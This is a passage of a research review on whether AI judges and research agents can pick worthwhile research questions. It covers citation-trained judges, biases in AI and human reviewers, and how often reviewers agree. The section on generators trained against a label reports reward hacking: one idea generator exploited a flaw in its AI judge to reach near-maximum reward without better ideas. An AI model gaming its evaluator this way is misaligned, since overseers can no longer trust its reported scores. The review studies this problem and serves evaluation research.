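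The models may also have learned shortcuts, especially in psychology. Two of the four journals in psychology's top tier, *Psychological Bulletin* and the *Annual Review of Psychology*, publish many reviews. The *Journal of Happiness Studies* is in the third tier and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* in the fourth. A model could therefore score well by rating reviews as exceptional, papers on happiness as fair and papers on religion as limited, without judging the research questions. Gong and colleagues say the review journals may be a problem, but attribute psychology's high score to its standardised way of publishing.

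They also argue that if surface cues were enough, the untrained models would have done better than chance, since those models have probably read about journal rankings. I don't think this follows, because an untrained model can't know that this particular test counts happiness research as "fair". They have better evidence from changing the prompt, which helped the leading models only modestly, including when it referred to journals, but they tried this only in management.

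Gong and colleagues also tested how far the learned judgement carries over. When they cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, GPT-4.1's accuracy in management fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model apparently relied much more on how the authors had framed their question. When they gave economics pitches to the GPT-4.1 trained on management, it scored 43.5%, slightly below the 44.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored without this training. This result is another reason for caution about Li's ratings of economics papers.

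### Citations as the label

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations over all future years. Nobody can observe this, so they use each paper's citations so far. From 2.1 million preprints they built 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The papers in each pair come from the same subfield and were published at about the same time, and the more cited one leads by at least 8 citations and by at least 30%. A paper with 40 citations could be paired with one that has 25, but not with one that has 33.

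Their model, Scientific Judge, reads two titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and names the paper with more citations. During training it gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests it had to be right with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The larger of its two main versions, built on Qwen3-30B, did as follows:

| What it had to predict | Before training | After training |
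|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

These are impressive results for a small model, although GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without special training. The test pairs are easier than most real choices. In the main test, the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser, and at least 32 more, and the conference papers came from the top and bottom tenth of reviewers' scores.

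Tong and colleagues then used a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge to train a generator, Scientific Thinker. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight ideas for follow-up research. The judge compares each idea with the other seven, and the idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so an idea that beats five gets 0.71.

To evaluate the generator, three language models voted on which of two ideas would get more citations. They preferred the trained generator's idea to the untrained one's for 81.5% of 200 papers. The trained generator also won an average of 54.2% of comparisons with ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although it lost to Gemini more often than it won. Those three models were also the judges.

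No person rated the ideas or carried them out. The evaluators also received the same prompt as the judge that had supplied the reward, so the test closely matched the generator's training. When Tong and colleagues trained a generator with an ordinary Qwen3-4B judge, which had not been trained on citation data, that generator still won 73.0% of its comparisons with the untrained one. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against any AI judge with this prompt, and the citation data added 8.5 points.

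Tong and colleagues reply that the three evaluators together are right about 84% of the time on pairs of published papers. That supports using them to compare papers. But Sternlicht and colleagues found that a judge that does well on human ideas can do much worse on machine-written ones. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real potential, and suggest carrying out some of the ideas.

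### Predicting which idea will work

Experimental results are a more objective label than citations. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods compared in the same paper and trained GPT-4.1 to predict which method won on more benchmarks. The trained model, using a search tool for earlier papers, predicted 77% of 1,585 pairs correctly. Before this training, GPT-4.1 did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

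Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs about language models to 25 experts, five for each topic. The experts' majority answer was right on 22 pairs, and the trained system was right on 29. With so few pairs, the true gap could easily be much smaller or larger. The experts seem to have found the task very hard, since even the best expert on each topic, picked after the results were known, was right only 60% of the time.

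The most relevant test for research agents used projects from the Stanford follow-up study, whose results weren't yet public. The system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat the existing method in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't make the system choose it, and the system showed only a slight bias towards longer descriptions. They also had a language model propose other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. For 34 of these, accuracy fell below 62% on pairs where the shortcut would have given the wrong answer.

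Both ideas in a pair pursue the same goal, so even a good predictor of this kind would not show whether that goal is important. One of Wen and colleagues' examples compares two jailbreaking methods, which are ways of getting a model to break its safety rules. The system only has to predict which attack will succeed more often, not whether anyone needs a better one. In the drinking-water case, it might correctly pick the better of two ways to read a test strip, but someone would already have decided that reading test strips was the problem to solve. Such a predictor could still help an agent that had found a good question and needed to choose an approach.

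### Comparing proposals with next year's papers

Zhong and colleagues used the choices of a whole research community as their standard. They had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four areas of computer science as it stood at the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that researchers released between January and August 2026.

A language model compared the proposals with the papers part by part, including the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. As a benchmark, Zhong and colleagues measured how often the 2026 papers matched one another. The proposals reached about 26% of this human level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. The table shows the share of human papers on machine learning systems that had a match on each part, for two of the six models when the agents received a topic:

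| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Each model wrote only 300 proposals for this comparison, far fewer than there were papers. But when Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as papers, the match still levelled off well below the human level.

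Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is turning a recognised problem into a concrete approach, more than finding the directions a community works on. The approaches do match least, but the models also missed most of the problems. DeepSeek's proposals matched about 6% as many problems as other human papers did.

The evidence on broad directions also depends on help the agents received. In automated research, when each agent got a topic and could read other agents' proposals, DeepSeek's proposals covered nearly all of the common tasks and methods, but only about half of the common task-method combinations. When the agents chose their own directions, as an agent working alone must, the same number of proposals covered just 36 distinct tasks, compared with 200 in the human papers.

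An agent can match the research community's choices and still be wrong about which questions matter. Suppose that in 2026 nobody studies whether families stop drinking their tap water after a bad lead test, because no funder has thought of the question. An agent that proposes this study gets no credit, while one that proposes the year's most fashionable topic probably does. *HindSight* (2026), which scores ideas by the impact of similar papers published later, likewise acknowledges that an idea can score zero because nobody pursued it within 30 months.

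Zhong and colleagues' own data give no sign that models that match more human ideas write better proposals. Eleven reviewers scored 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, whose proposals matched the most human ideas, got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek matched far fewer but scored 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5, and did better than the papers on soundness and contribution. Each model's average covers only about 16 proposals.

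Zhong and colleagues agree that a high match doesn't imply high quality and describe their benchmark as a measure of what communities chose. They still think the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities, because reviewers gave them 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for the matched ones. But the two groups' overall ratings were almost the same, at 37.9 and 39.2. The human papers also had an advantage on expected success, since researchers often drop failing projects before they become papers. The reviewers may also share the community's taste and so overlook the same opportunities.

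### Prestige, fashion and unusual questions

Gong and colleagues criticise the use of citations as a label because citations take years to accumulate and depend on journal prestige and the authors' connections. Tong and colleagues tested part of this objection on 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in each pair written by the same computer scientist in the same subfield and within the same three months. Training improved accuracy about as much on these pairs as on other pairs, so the judge hasn't simply learned to recognise famous authors. But this doesn't rule out an effect of prestigious venues, because the same person can publish at both a leading conference and an obscure workshop.

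Journal tiers avoid the delay, but they measure prestige. Gong and colleagues defend them by arguing that although individual reviewers are unreliable, thousands of their decisions together produce a consistent ranking. Combining decisions tends to cancel out random errors, but not a preference that most reviewers share. If nearly all reviewers find replications boring, their combined decisions will undervalue replications, and a model trained on those decisions will learn to do the same.

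Popularity is harder to separate from value, because a paper on a crowded topic has more readers who might cite it. Tong and colleagues present their judge's success at predicting online attention as evidence that its judgement generalises, but that success could equally mean that the judge has learned what attracts attention. Training still helped on pairs with very similar topics, so the judge has learned more than which broad topics are popular. Standards also change over time. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent articles, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on newer articles, and it rated far too many ideas as exceptional.

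Training on these records probably disadvantages unusual questions most. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers get few citations at first and become influential much later. Their test on papers from 2025 used citations counted in July 2026, when the oldest paper was less than 19 months old. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant theories. The records also contain nothing about questions that nobody pursued, so a model can't learn from them which of those questions deserved more attention.

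Gong and colleagues suggest acting directly on their models' most confident ratings and leaving the uncertain cases to reviewers, whom they don't want to replace. This could save a lot of time on ordinary submissions, but it would be risky for an unusual question. A model that is well calibrated on typical articles may be poorly calibrated on a question unlike any of them, and if it confidently rated that question low, no person would look at it.

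Policy relevance is also a gap, because there is no large record of which answers changed an official's decision. DellaVigna and colleagues followed up 73 city trials, while Gong and colleagues used thousands of articles in each field. Training a model on journals or citations may teach it something about theoretical significance, but is unlikely to teach it what a water company needs to know.

### When a generator trains against the label

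Even a rough proxy can be useful for ranking ideas. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.4 with the true value of ideas, and both follow bell curves. If an agent picks the highest-scoring idea out of 1,000, that idea's score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and its true value about 1.3. The idea is much worse than its score suggests, but still much better than a random pick.

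This calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same, but it may change once a generator is trained on the scores. Training rewards whatever raises the score, including features unrelated to value in the original papers. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which an idea generator learned to exploit a flaw in its AI judge. The average reward rose from almost zero to nearly the maximum, although the ideas hadn't improved. The researchers noticed only when they read samples with perfect scores. They then changed the judge.

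Generators can also become repetitive when the reward is a real experimental result. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model, and a program ran each proposal and measured the result. Late in training, 119 of 128 sampled ideas were one of two simple changes. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 while the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. This is a problem for research because one excellent idea is usually more useful than a hundred safe ones. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) similarly finds that agents that repeatedly edit code to improve a score settle on edits that reliably improve the score, sometimes without improving the system.

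*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) reports a positive result. All three evaluators rated a generator trained on a learned measure of impact above both the original model and one that had only imitated examples. But the evaluators were again language models. This is a concern because in *HindSight*, the ideas that the AI judge rated most novel tended to have less impact later. *HindSight* warns that training a generator to score well with such judges could produce ideas that sound impressive but have little substance.

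Developers can make a reward harder to exploit. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate generator for each researcher's taste, and has another model rewrite every idea in neutral language before scoring it, so that persuasive wording alone doesn't help. It also subtracts points if an idea repackages existing work or would have limited value even if it succeeded. Many reviewers of proposals miss this second weakness, but an AI judge decides when to apply the penalty for it. Researchers could have experts blindly compare a generator's questions from before and after training, and then carry out studies on a random sample of both, to find out whether it has learned to ask better questions.

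## When the agent judges its own questions

A research agent can write hundreds of questions within hours, and often chooses among them with the same language model that wrote them. A longer list is more likely to contain an excellent question, but this helps only if the agent can recognise it.

Suppose an agent scores $N$ independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores correlate at $r$ with true quality, and scores and quality jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), the expected quality of the chosen question is

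$$r\times m(N)$$

standard deviations above average. Here $m(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. The same assumptions give the probability that the judge prefers the better of two random candidates:

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

A judge that is right 60% of the time, like the best model in TASTE, would have an $r$ of about 0.31, and its pick from 100 candidates would be 0.78 standard deviations above average. A judge that is right 77% of the time, the human figure in TASTE, would have an $r$ of about 0.75, and its pick would be 1.9 standard deviations above average. The better judge would need only four candidates to match the weaker one's pick from 100, while the weaker judge would need roughly a billion to match the better one's.

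These numbers illustrate the formula and aren't estimated from a benchmark. TASTE measures agreement with individual researchers on pairs they saw as far apart, and nobody knows how well anyone's scores correlate with true quality. Real candidate questions also aren't independent. If an agent's 100 questions are really 10 questions in different words, $m(N)$ is closer to 1.54 than to 2.51.

### Biases that change the choice

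A model that judges its own questions may have the same blind spots as judge that it had as author. If it proposed lead test strips without knowing about the earlier failures, it will probably score the proposal high for novelty too. It may also prefer its own style, or mistake a persuasive write-up for a good question. How much harm this does depends on whether the bias affects all candidates equally. The score of candidate $i$ can be written as

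$$s_i=q_i+b+u_i+e_i$$

where $q_i$ is its true quality, $b$ is a bias that all candidates share, $u_i$ is a bias that differs between candidates, and $e_i$ is random error. The shared bias adds the same amount to every score, so it changes neither the order nor $r$. If quality has a variance of 1 and the other terms are independent of it and of each other,

$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

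With $\sigma_e^2$ at 0.78 and no varying bias, $r$ is 0.75. If differences in how persuasive the write-ups are affect the scores as much as differences in quality do, so that $\sigma_u^2$ is 1, $r$ falls to 0.60 and the best of 100 falls from 1.9 to 1.5. Both fall further if weak questions tend to have the more persuasive write-ups. With a correlation of −0.5 between $u$ and $q$, $r$ is 0.375 and the best of 100 is 0.94.

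A bias shared by all of an agent's own questions still matters if the agent must decide whether any are good enough to pursue, or compares them with questions from people. The physics study by Liu and colleagues shows how large such a bias can be. Human reviewers gave human and AI research plans almost the same average score. When two AI reviewers scored the same 32 plans, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans 4.47 out of 5 and the human plans 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. Both preferred the AI plans in all eight projects, while the human reviewers preferred the human plan in five.

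The AI reviewers scored the human plans about the same as the human reviewers did, so nearly all the disagreement was about the AI plans. The gap in scores was largest for clarity and resource planning, and smallest for whether the methods suited the goal. Plans score higher under the scoring guide for a logical sequence of steps and a precise list of tools, which AI plans reliably include, so the AI reviewers may have applied the guide more literally. Both AI reviewers also recognised the origin of every plan, but the gap was just as large when a model scored the plans before being asked who wrote them.

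If every candidate comes from an AI, a one-point bonus for AI plans wouldn't change which one wins, as long as they all get the same bonus. But the bonus may have differed between assistants. Among the three AI assistants, the human reviewers scored ChatGPT's plans lowest, and both AI reviewers scored them highest. With only eight plans per assistant, this could be chance. If it isn't, this kind of bias can change how the candidates rank.

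### Self-preference

Self-preference does not easily explain that result, since Claude scored ChatGPT's plans above Claude's. Other studies of research ideas do find some self-preference. *AlphaIdeaBench* ran one idea generator on several language models and had two judges rank the results. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked its own ideas first, and GPT-5 mini ranked those from GPT-5.4 mini first. The two rankings were otherwise similar, with an overall correlation of 0.83.

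*IdeaScientist* (2026) measures how much more a judge favours its own model family than other judges do. This excess was negligible for Qwen3.6-27B and higher for Claude 4.8. But the measure can't detect a preference that all the judges share, such as the one in the physics study.

Some of what looks like self-preference may be uncertainty. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by accident. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and checked whether the judge voted for it as often. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, only about half of the results remained statistically significant. They attribute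 about 90% of the measured self-preference, on average, to uncertainty.

The tasks included mathematics, code and summaries, and most of the models were old and fairly small. On one test of helpful answers, the remaining bias in the Qwen 2.5 family was about zero in the three smallest models but 12 percentage points in the largest. Current models are much larger still, so it is too early to dismiss self-preference. Researchers could apply the same control to research questions by having experts pick out equally weak questions from different models.

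A judge's uncertainty is still a problem for an agent choosing a question, because random votes lower $r$ just as biased ones do. Replacing the judge with another model only helps if the other model is less uncertain.

### Prestige, length and order

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favour famous authors. They took 330 economics papers and made 27 versions of each, one anonymous and the others with different author names or universities. Four language models then rated each version for publication in a leading journal, from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

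GPT-4o mini scored papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the name of a top male economist than when they were anonymous. That gap is larger than the one between its scores for papers from journals ranked 1 to 25 and those ranked 51 to 75. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 also gave papers with famous names higher scores, but Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't. All four models gave higher scores to papers labelled as coming from MIT or Harvard. Papers with unknown names showed no detectable difference in score from anonymous papers, so hiding the names should remove this bias. An agent's own questions have no famous authors, but the bias could affect its scores when a list mixes them with questions from people.

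A paper's length is harder to hide. In the same study, scores rose with length up to about 23,000 words and then fell. Pataranutaporn and colleagues didn't vary the length of a given paper, so the longer papers may have been better. After adjusting for length, GPT-4o mini rated 120 AI-generated papers about half a point above papers from the top 25 journals. I wouldn't put much weight on that gap, because the AI papers averaged only about 1,400 words and it depends heavily on the adjustment.

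The best evidence on whether AI judges favor longer research proposals comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared 14 AI judges with more than 6,000 expert votes. When two systems were about equally strong, the AI judges chose the longer proposal in 51% to 62% of decisive verdicts, depending on the criterion. The experts chose it 53% to 59% of the time, so they seem to have nearly the same bias toward length.

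Chen and colleagues also swapped the order of the proposals in 500 comparisons for each of 11 judges. The resulting rankings of systems correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. But order effects largely cancel out in such a ranking, so an agent choosing between two questions may still get a different answer if it swaps their order. An easy fix is APE's rule of asking in both orders and treating conflicting answers as a tie.

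### Whether an agent's ranking predicts outside ratings

Kanke is the most direct test of how well an agent ranks its own proposals. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language technology. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing, once working alone and once as a team of copies. After a separate agent attempted all the experiments, three AI auditors ranked each set of five by research value without seeing the original ranking.

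The experiment the model ranked first was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But this was only 3 percentage points better than always choosing the experiment the model wrote first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Models ranked the experiment they wrote first at the top 47% of the time.

This order may reflect some real judgement, since a model might write its best idea first, but it also seems to reflect how obvious an idea is. Kanke had all six models list obvious follow-up experiments to each paper, and 61% of the experiments written first were on these lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The auditors also tended to rank obvious experiments higher, so part of the agreement may come from a shared preference for them. Kanke then used the auditors' separate ratings and a literature search to label experiments as sound, valuable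 and new, and first choices received this label no more often than random picks.

No human rated anything in this study, and two of the three auditors were among the models under test. The 2024 Stanford study provides some human evidence. Its reviewers preferred the ideas a person had picked from the system's output over those the system had ranked highest.

Evans has much more human data, with 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists who judged AI-generated ideas based on the scientists' own papers. Three AI judges used the same scoring guide, and none of their scores correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any criterion. By the formula above, if $r$ were 0.35, a judge's top pick from 100 ideas would on average be 0.88 standard deviations above the mean in the scientists' ratings. The judges gave most ideas similar, moderately high scores. Explicitly encouraging them to use the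 extremes of the nine-point scale increased the spread by only a third of a point.

Other studies find much better agreement:

| Study | AI judge and experts | Expert and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 59.5% to 72.6% agreement | 56.8% agreement |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 68% agreement | 58% agreement |
| *IdeaScientist* | correlation of 0.51 to 0.59 (best three judges) | correlation of 0.56 |

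These comparisons make the judges look somewhat better than they are. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used only 10 pairs of research reports, and the 95% confidence interval for its judge is 54% to 80%. *IdeaScientist* compares the judges' scores with the average of two experts, which gives them the same advantage that GPT-5 Pro had in the Unjournal comparison. A third expert who agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other would correlate with their average at about 0.63, slightly higher than any of the judges did.

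In Chen and colleagues' study, the proposals came from systems of very different strength, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, so a judge could do well by recognising the more detailed work of a stronger model. An agent comparing its own questions can't rely on this difference, because the same model wrote them all. Evans's data are closer to this situation, since each scientist compared ideas about a single puzzle, but those ideas came from several models and the judges date from 2025.

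### A judge from another model family

Fujimura's outside critic and APE's judge are each a different model from the author. This should reduce self-preference, but it can't remove a bias that models from different companies share. All the AI reviewers in the physics study favoured AI plans, whichever company had made them. Evans found no evidence that models from the same company have more similar ideas than models from different companies, so switching to another company's model may not bring in a very different point of view.

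Having an agent judge its own questions may change the ranking somewhat. In Kanke's study, an agent's ranking agreed more with judges from the same provider than with judges from other providers. Kanke also had agents forecast whether their experiments would reach a threshold set in advance. Averaging six models' forecasts reduced the average squared error slightly, from 0.192 for the agents' own forecasts to 0.179. But predicting a result is easier to check than judging its importance, so it isn't clear that averaging would help as much with choosing a question.

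To avoid self-preference, *HindSight* had Qwen3-32B score ideas written by Llama 3.3, a model from a different family. The novelty scores correlated at −0.29 with the impact of similar papers published later. If that correlation held for longer lists, the idea rated most novel out of 100 would score about 0.7 standard deviations below average on this impact measure, and the top pick from an even longer list would score lower.

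Some of the negative correlation is unavoidable, because an unusual idea is less likely to resemble any later paper. But the examples suggest that the judge also gave higher scores to impressive wording. A broad proposal for a game-theoretic framework to align several AI agents got 8 out of 10 and matched no later paper, while a specific proposal for making image generators more efficient got 7.33 and matched a paper with 53 citations.

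### Evidence and separate criteria

An agent can also give its judge more to go on. Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *InnoEval*, describe a system that searches papers, websites and code for evidence about an idea. It then simulates five reviewers with different backgrounds, and a separate evaluator scores each of five criteria. The test used ideas taken from submissions to two machine learning conferences, and the system had to predict the conferences' decisions:

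| Task | Same model, plain prompt | Best earlier system | InnoEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted or rejected | 40.6% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Better of two, clear gap | 46.5% | 74.4% | 80.8% |
| Better of two, adjacent grades | 40.5% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Best of four | 36.6% | 49.4% | 65.1% |

This is a considerable improvement, at a cost of $0.42 per idea. Accuracy fell when Qiao and colleagues removed the step that links evidence to parts of the idea, removed the reviewers' different backgrounds, or limited the search to papers. But on pairs with adjacent grades, which are probably most like the choices an agent faces on its shortlist, InnoEval was only 3 points better than the best earlier system.

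The ideas also came from human papers, and Sternlicht and colleagues found that a judge that does well at rating the novelty of such ideas can do much worse on machine-written ones. In Evans's study of AI ideas, the judge that could search the web did best, but its correlation still didn't exceed 0.35. Giving judges a description of the scientist's own ideas helped in most settings but made the judge with web search worse at rating novelty. Retrieved evidence seems worth having, but nobody has shown that it makes an agent good at choosing between its own questions.

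Qiao and colleagues didn't test whether using a separate evaluator for each criterion improves accuracy, but results in *HindSight* suggest that separate scores might. In its main set of ideas, judged feasibility correlated at +0.25 with later impact and judged novelty at −0.29, while the overall score had almost no relationship with impact. A single score can hide information that separate scores would keep. Someone still has to decide how to weigh the criteria, and significance may be the hardest to score. When experts rated 60 of the ideas, InnoEval's scores correlated above 0.5 with theirs on all five criteria, but the correlation for significance was among the weaker ones.

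### Small trial experiments

An agent can try several questions on a small scale before it commits to one, instead of asking another judge. Kanke's experiments show that this can take very little time and money. Half of them took 12 minutes or less to implement, and when one agent proposed them, a set of five cost about $15 on average to propose and run. The executor produced a result for 412 of the 415 experiments.

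An agent that kept only the experiments that reached their threshold would often draw the wrong conclusion. Four sets included nearly the same experiment, which tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three counted as successes because the agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points, but the fourth counted as a failure because its threshold was 8. Among all sound experiments that missed their threshold, the reviewers found half informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis.

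How good the trial is depends on which model designs it. Experiments by GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, were sound as often as those by GPT-6.1 Sol, but gave informative evidence about half as often (38% against 74%). A bad trial can also end a good project. For example, the agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on six approaches, mostly because of small artificial tests.

Kanke didn't let the agents revise their rankings after seeing the results, so the study can't show whether trials improve the rankings. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own experiments and comparing them with human researchers given the same budget. Even then, the trials would mostly show which approaches work rather than which questions are worth asking.

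## What human evaluators contribute and who sets the agenda

Most tests of an agent's judgement compare it with experts' opinions, so the tests can't be much better than those opinions. Experts who rate research ideas often disagree, as the safety researchers in TASTE and the graders in SnyderBench did. People who review finished papers disagree a lot too, so the disagreement probably isn't only because nobody has carried out the ideas yet.

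### How often reviewers agree

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In the 2021 experiment, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers (23%), according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In the first experiment, in 2014, the committees disagreed on 26% of 166 papers, so the conference's growth doesn't seem to have made its decisions more arbitrary.

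The 23% disagreement rate includes 118 papers, counted as agreements, that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate rises to 27%. But many of the disputed papers were borderline, and ignoring most disagreements of that kind lowers the rate to 16%.

The committees had particular trouble picking out the best papers. One chose 29 for a talk or special mention and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three, compared with about one expected by chance. An agent choosing one question from a hundred faces a task more like this than like deciding which papers to accept. Even co-authors, who know the work extremely well, disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked papers they had written together.

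Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, applied a model to public review scores and estimated that a new set of reviewers would have changed 20% to 25% of decisions at ICLR, a conference similar to NeurIPS, from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the same model predicted 21.9% disagreement for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the actual rate was 26.6% among papers that weren't withdrawn.

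Grant reviewers judge research before it happens, which is closer to judging a question. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review, and was 0.23 at the Research Council of Norway, by far the largest of the four. If a single review has an intraclass correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ independent reviews has one of

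$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.23, four reviewers reach 0.54. It takes 11 to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

These numbers also limit how often an AI judge can agree with a single reviewer. If scores follow bell curves, two reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.23 prefer the same application in about 57% of random pairs, which is almost exactly how often the experts in Chen and colleagues' study agreed about AI-generated proposals. Even a perfect judge, whose scores always matched those of an endless panel of reviewers, would correlate with a single reviewer at $\sqrt{0.23}$, or 0.48, and so would agree with that reviewer on only about 66% of pairs. An AI judge that agrees with individual experts 60% of the time may therefore be better than that figure suggests. These estimates don't apply directly to TASTE, because its pairs are far from random.

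Replacing unusually harsh or generous reviewers wouldn't reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Subject specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more debatable details or received more complex applications. Asking more experts therefore looks like a more promising way to get a better standard for testing AI than searching for the right expert.

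### Whether reviewers mark down novel proposals

Asking more experts doesn't help if most of them share a bias against novel ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) looked for this bias in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers and hid the applicants' names. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in about 21 million biomedical articles.

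Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. Overall, the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower on a ten-point scale than the least novel one, after adjustments for the topic, the applicant's record and features of the text. Without those adjustments, the gap shrinks to a quarter of a point and could be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments capture nearly all the relevant differences between proposals, but they acknowledge that highly novel research may really have worse prospects, in which case the reviewers were right to score it lower.

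In the 2024 Stanford study, by contrast, ideas with higher novelty ratings tended to get higher overall scores. The two results are compatible because the Stanford reviewers rated how new an idea seemed to them, while Boudreau and colleagues counted unusual combinations of keywords. A reviewer may like a new way of prompting a language model and still distrust a proposal that combines two subjects for the first time. If that distrust is mistaken, an AI trained on such reviews will learn it.

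Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random, which gives stronger evidence that reviewers are harsher on work close to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones. If a study compares human and AI ideas, and only the human ideas fall within the reviewers' specialities, the AI ideas could gain most of a point without being any better.

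### Ratings of the same idea a few weeks apart

Scientists' own judgments can also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same seven ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas were AI-generated and one was a human idea from a recent paper. The raters weren't told either time that a human idea was included.

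The two ratings of the repeated idea had only a moderate intraclass correlation (0.59). Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person's rating must change by more than 4.4 points out of 10 before we can be confident that their view has changed. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero. The study therefore provides much weaker evidence that scientists as a group became more generous than that individual ratings are noisy.

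Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI judge to the first ratings and used it to choose the next six AI ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first six. Subtracting the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea turned this gain into a loss of 0.16 points, and the researchers conclude that the improvement was temporary. But the interval around that loss runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning may still have helped. Nearly half of the ideas were the same both times, which also left little room for improvement.

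Anyone who trains or tests AI on such ratings should still take the result seriously. If a developer has experts rate the old system's ideas in March and the new system's in June, a rise of 0.3 points could come entirely from a change in how the experts score. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some ideas in every round. A simpler method is to mix the old and new ideas and have the same people rate them in one sitting, so that a generous mood raises both sets of scores. Noise is less of a problem for training, where thousands of ratings can average it out, than for a test with two or three raters per idea.

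The researchers' priorities were steadier than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity or other criteria. This suggests that people may be better at saying what they want from a research question than at scoring a particular one consistently.

### Where people can step in

People can influence an agent's choice of question at several points, with very different demands on their time:

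| What people do | Expert time | What it can catch | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the research area | Minutes to write down, longer to agree on | Research on subjects nobody needs | A poor question within the area |
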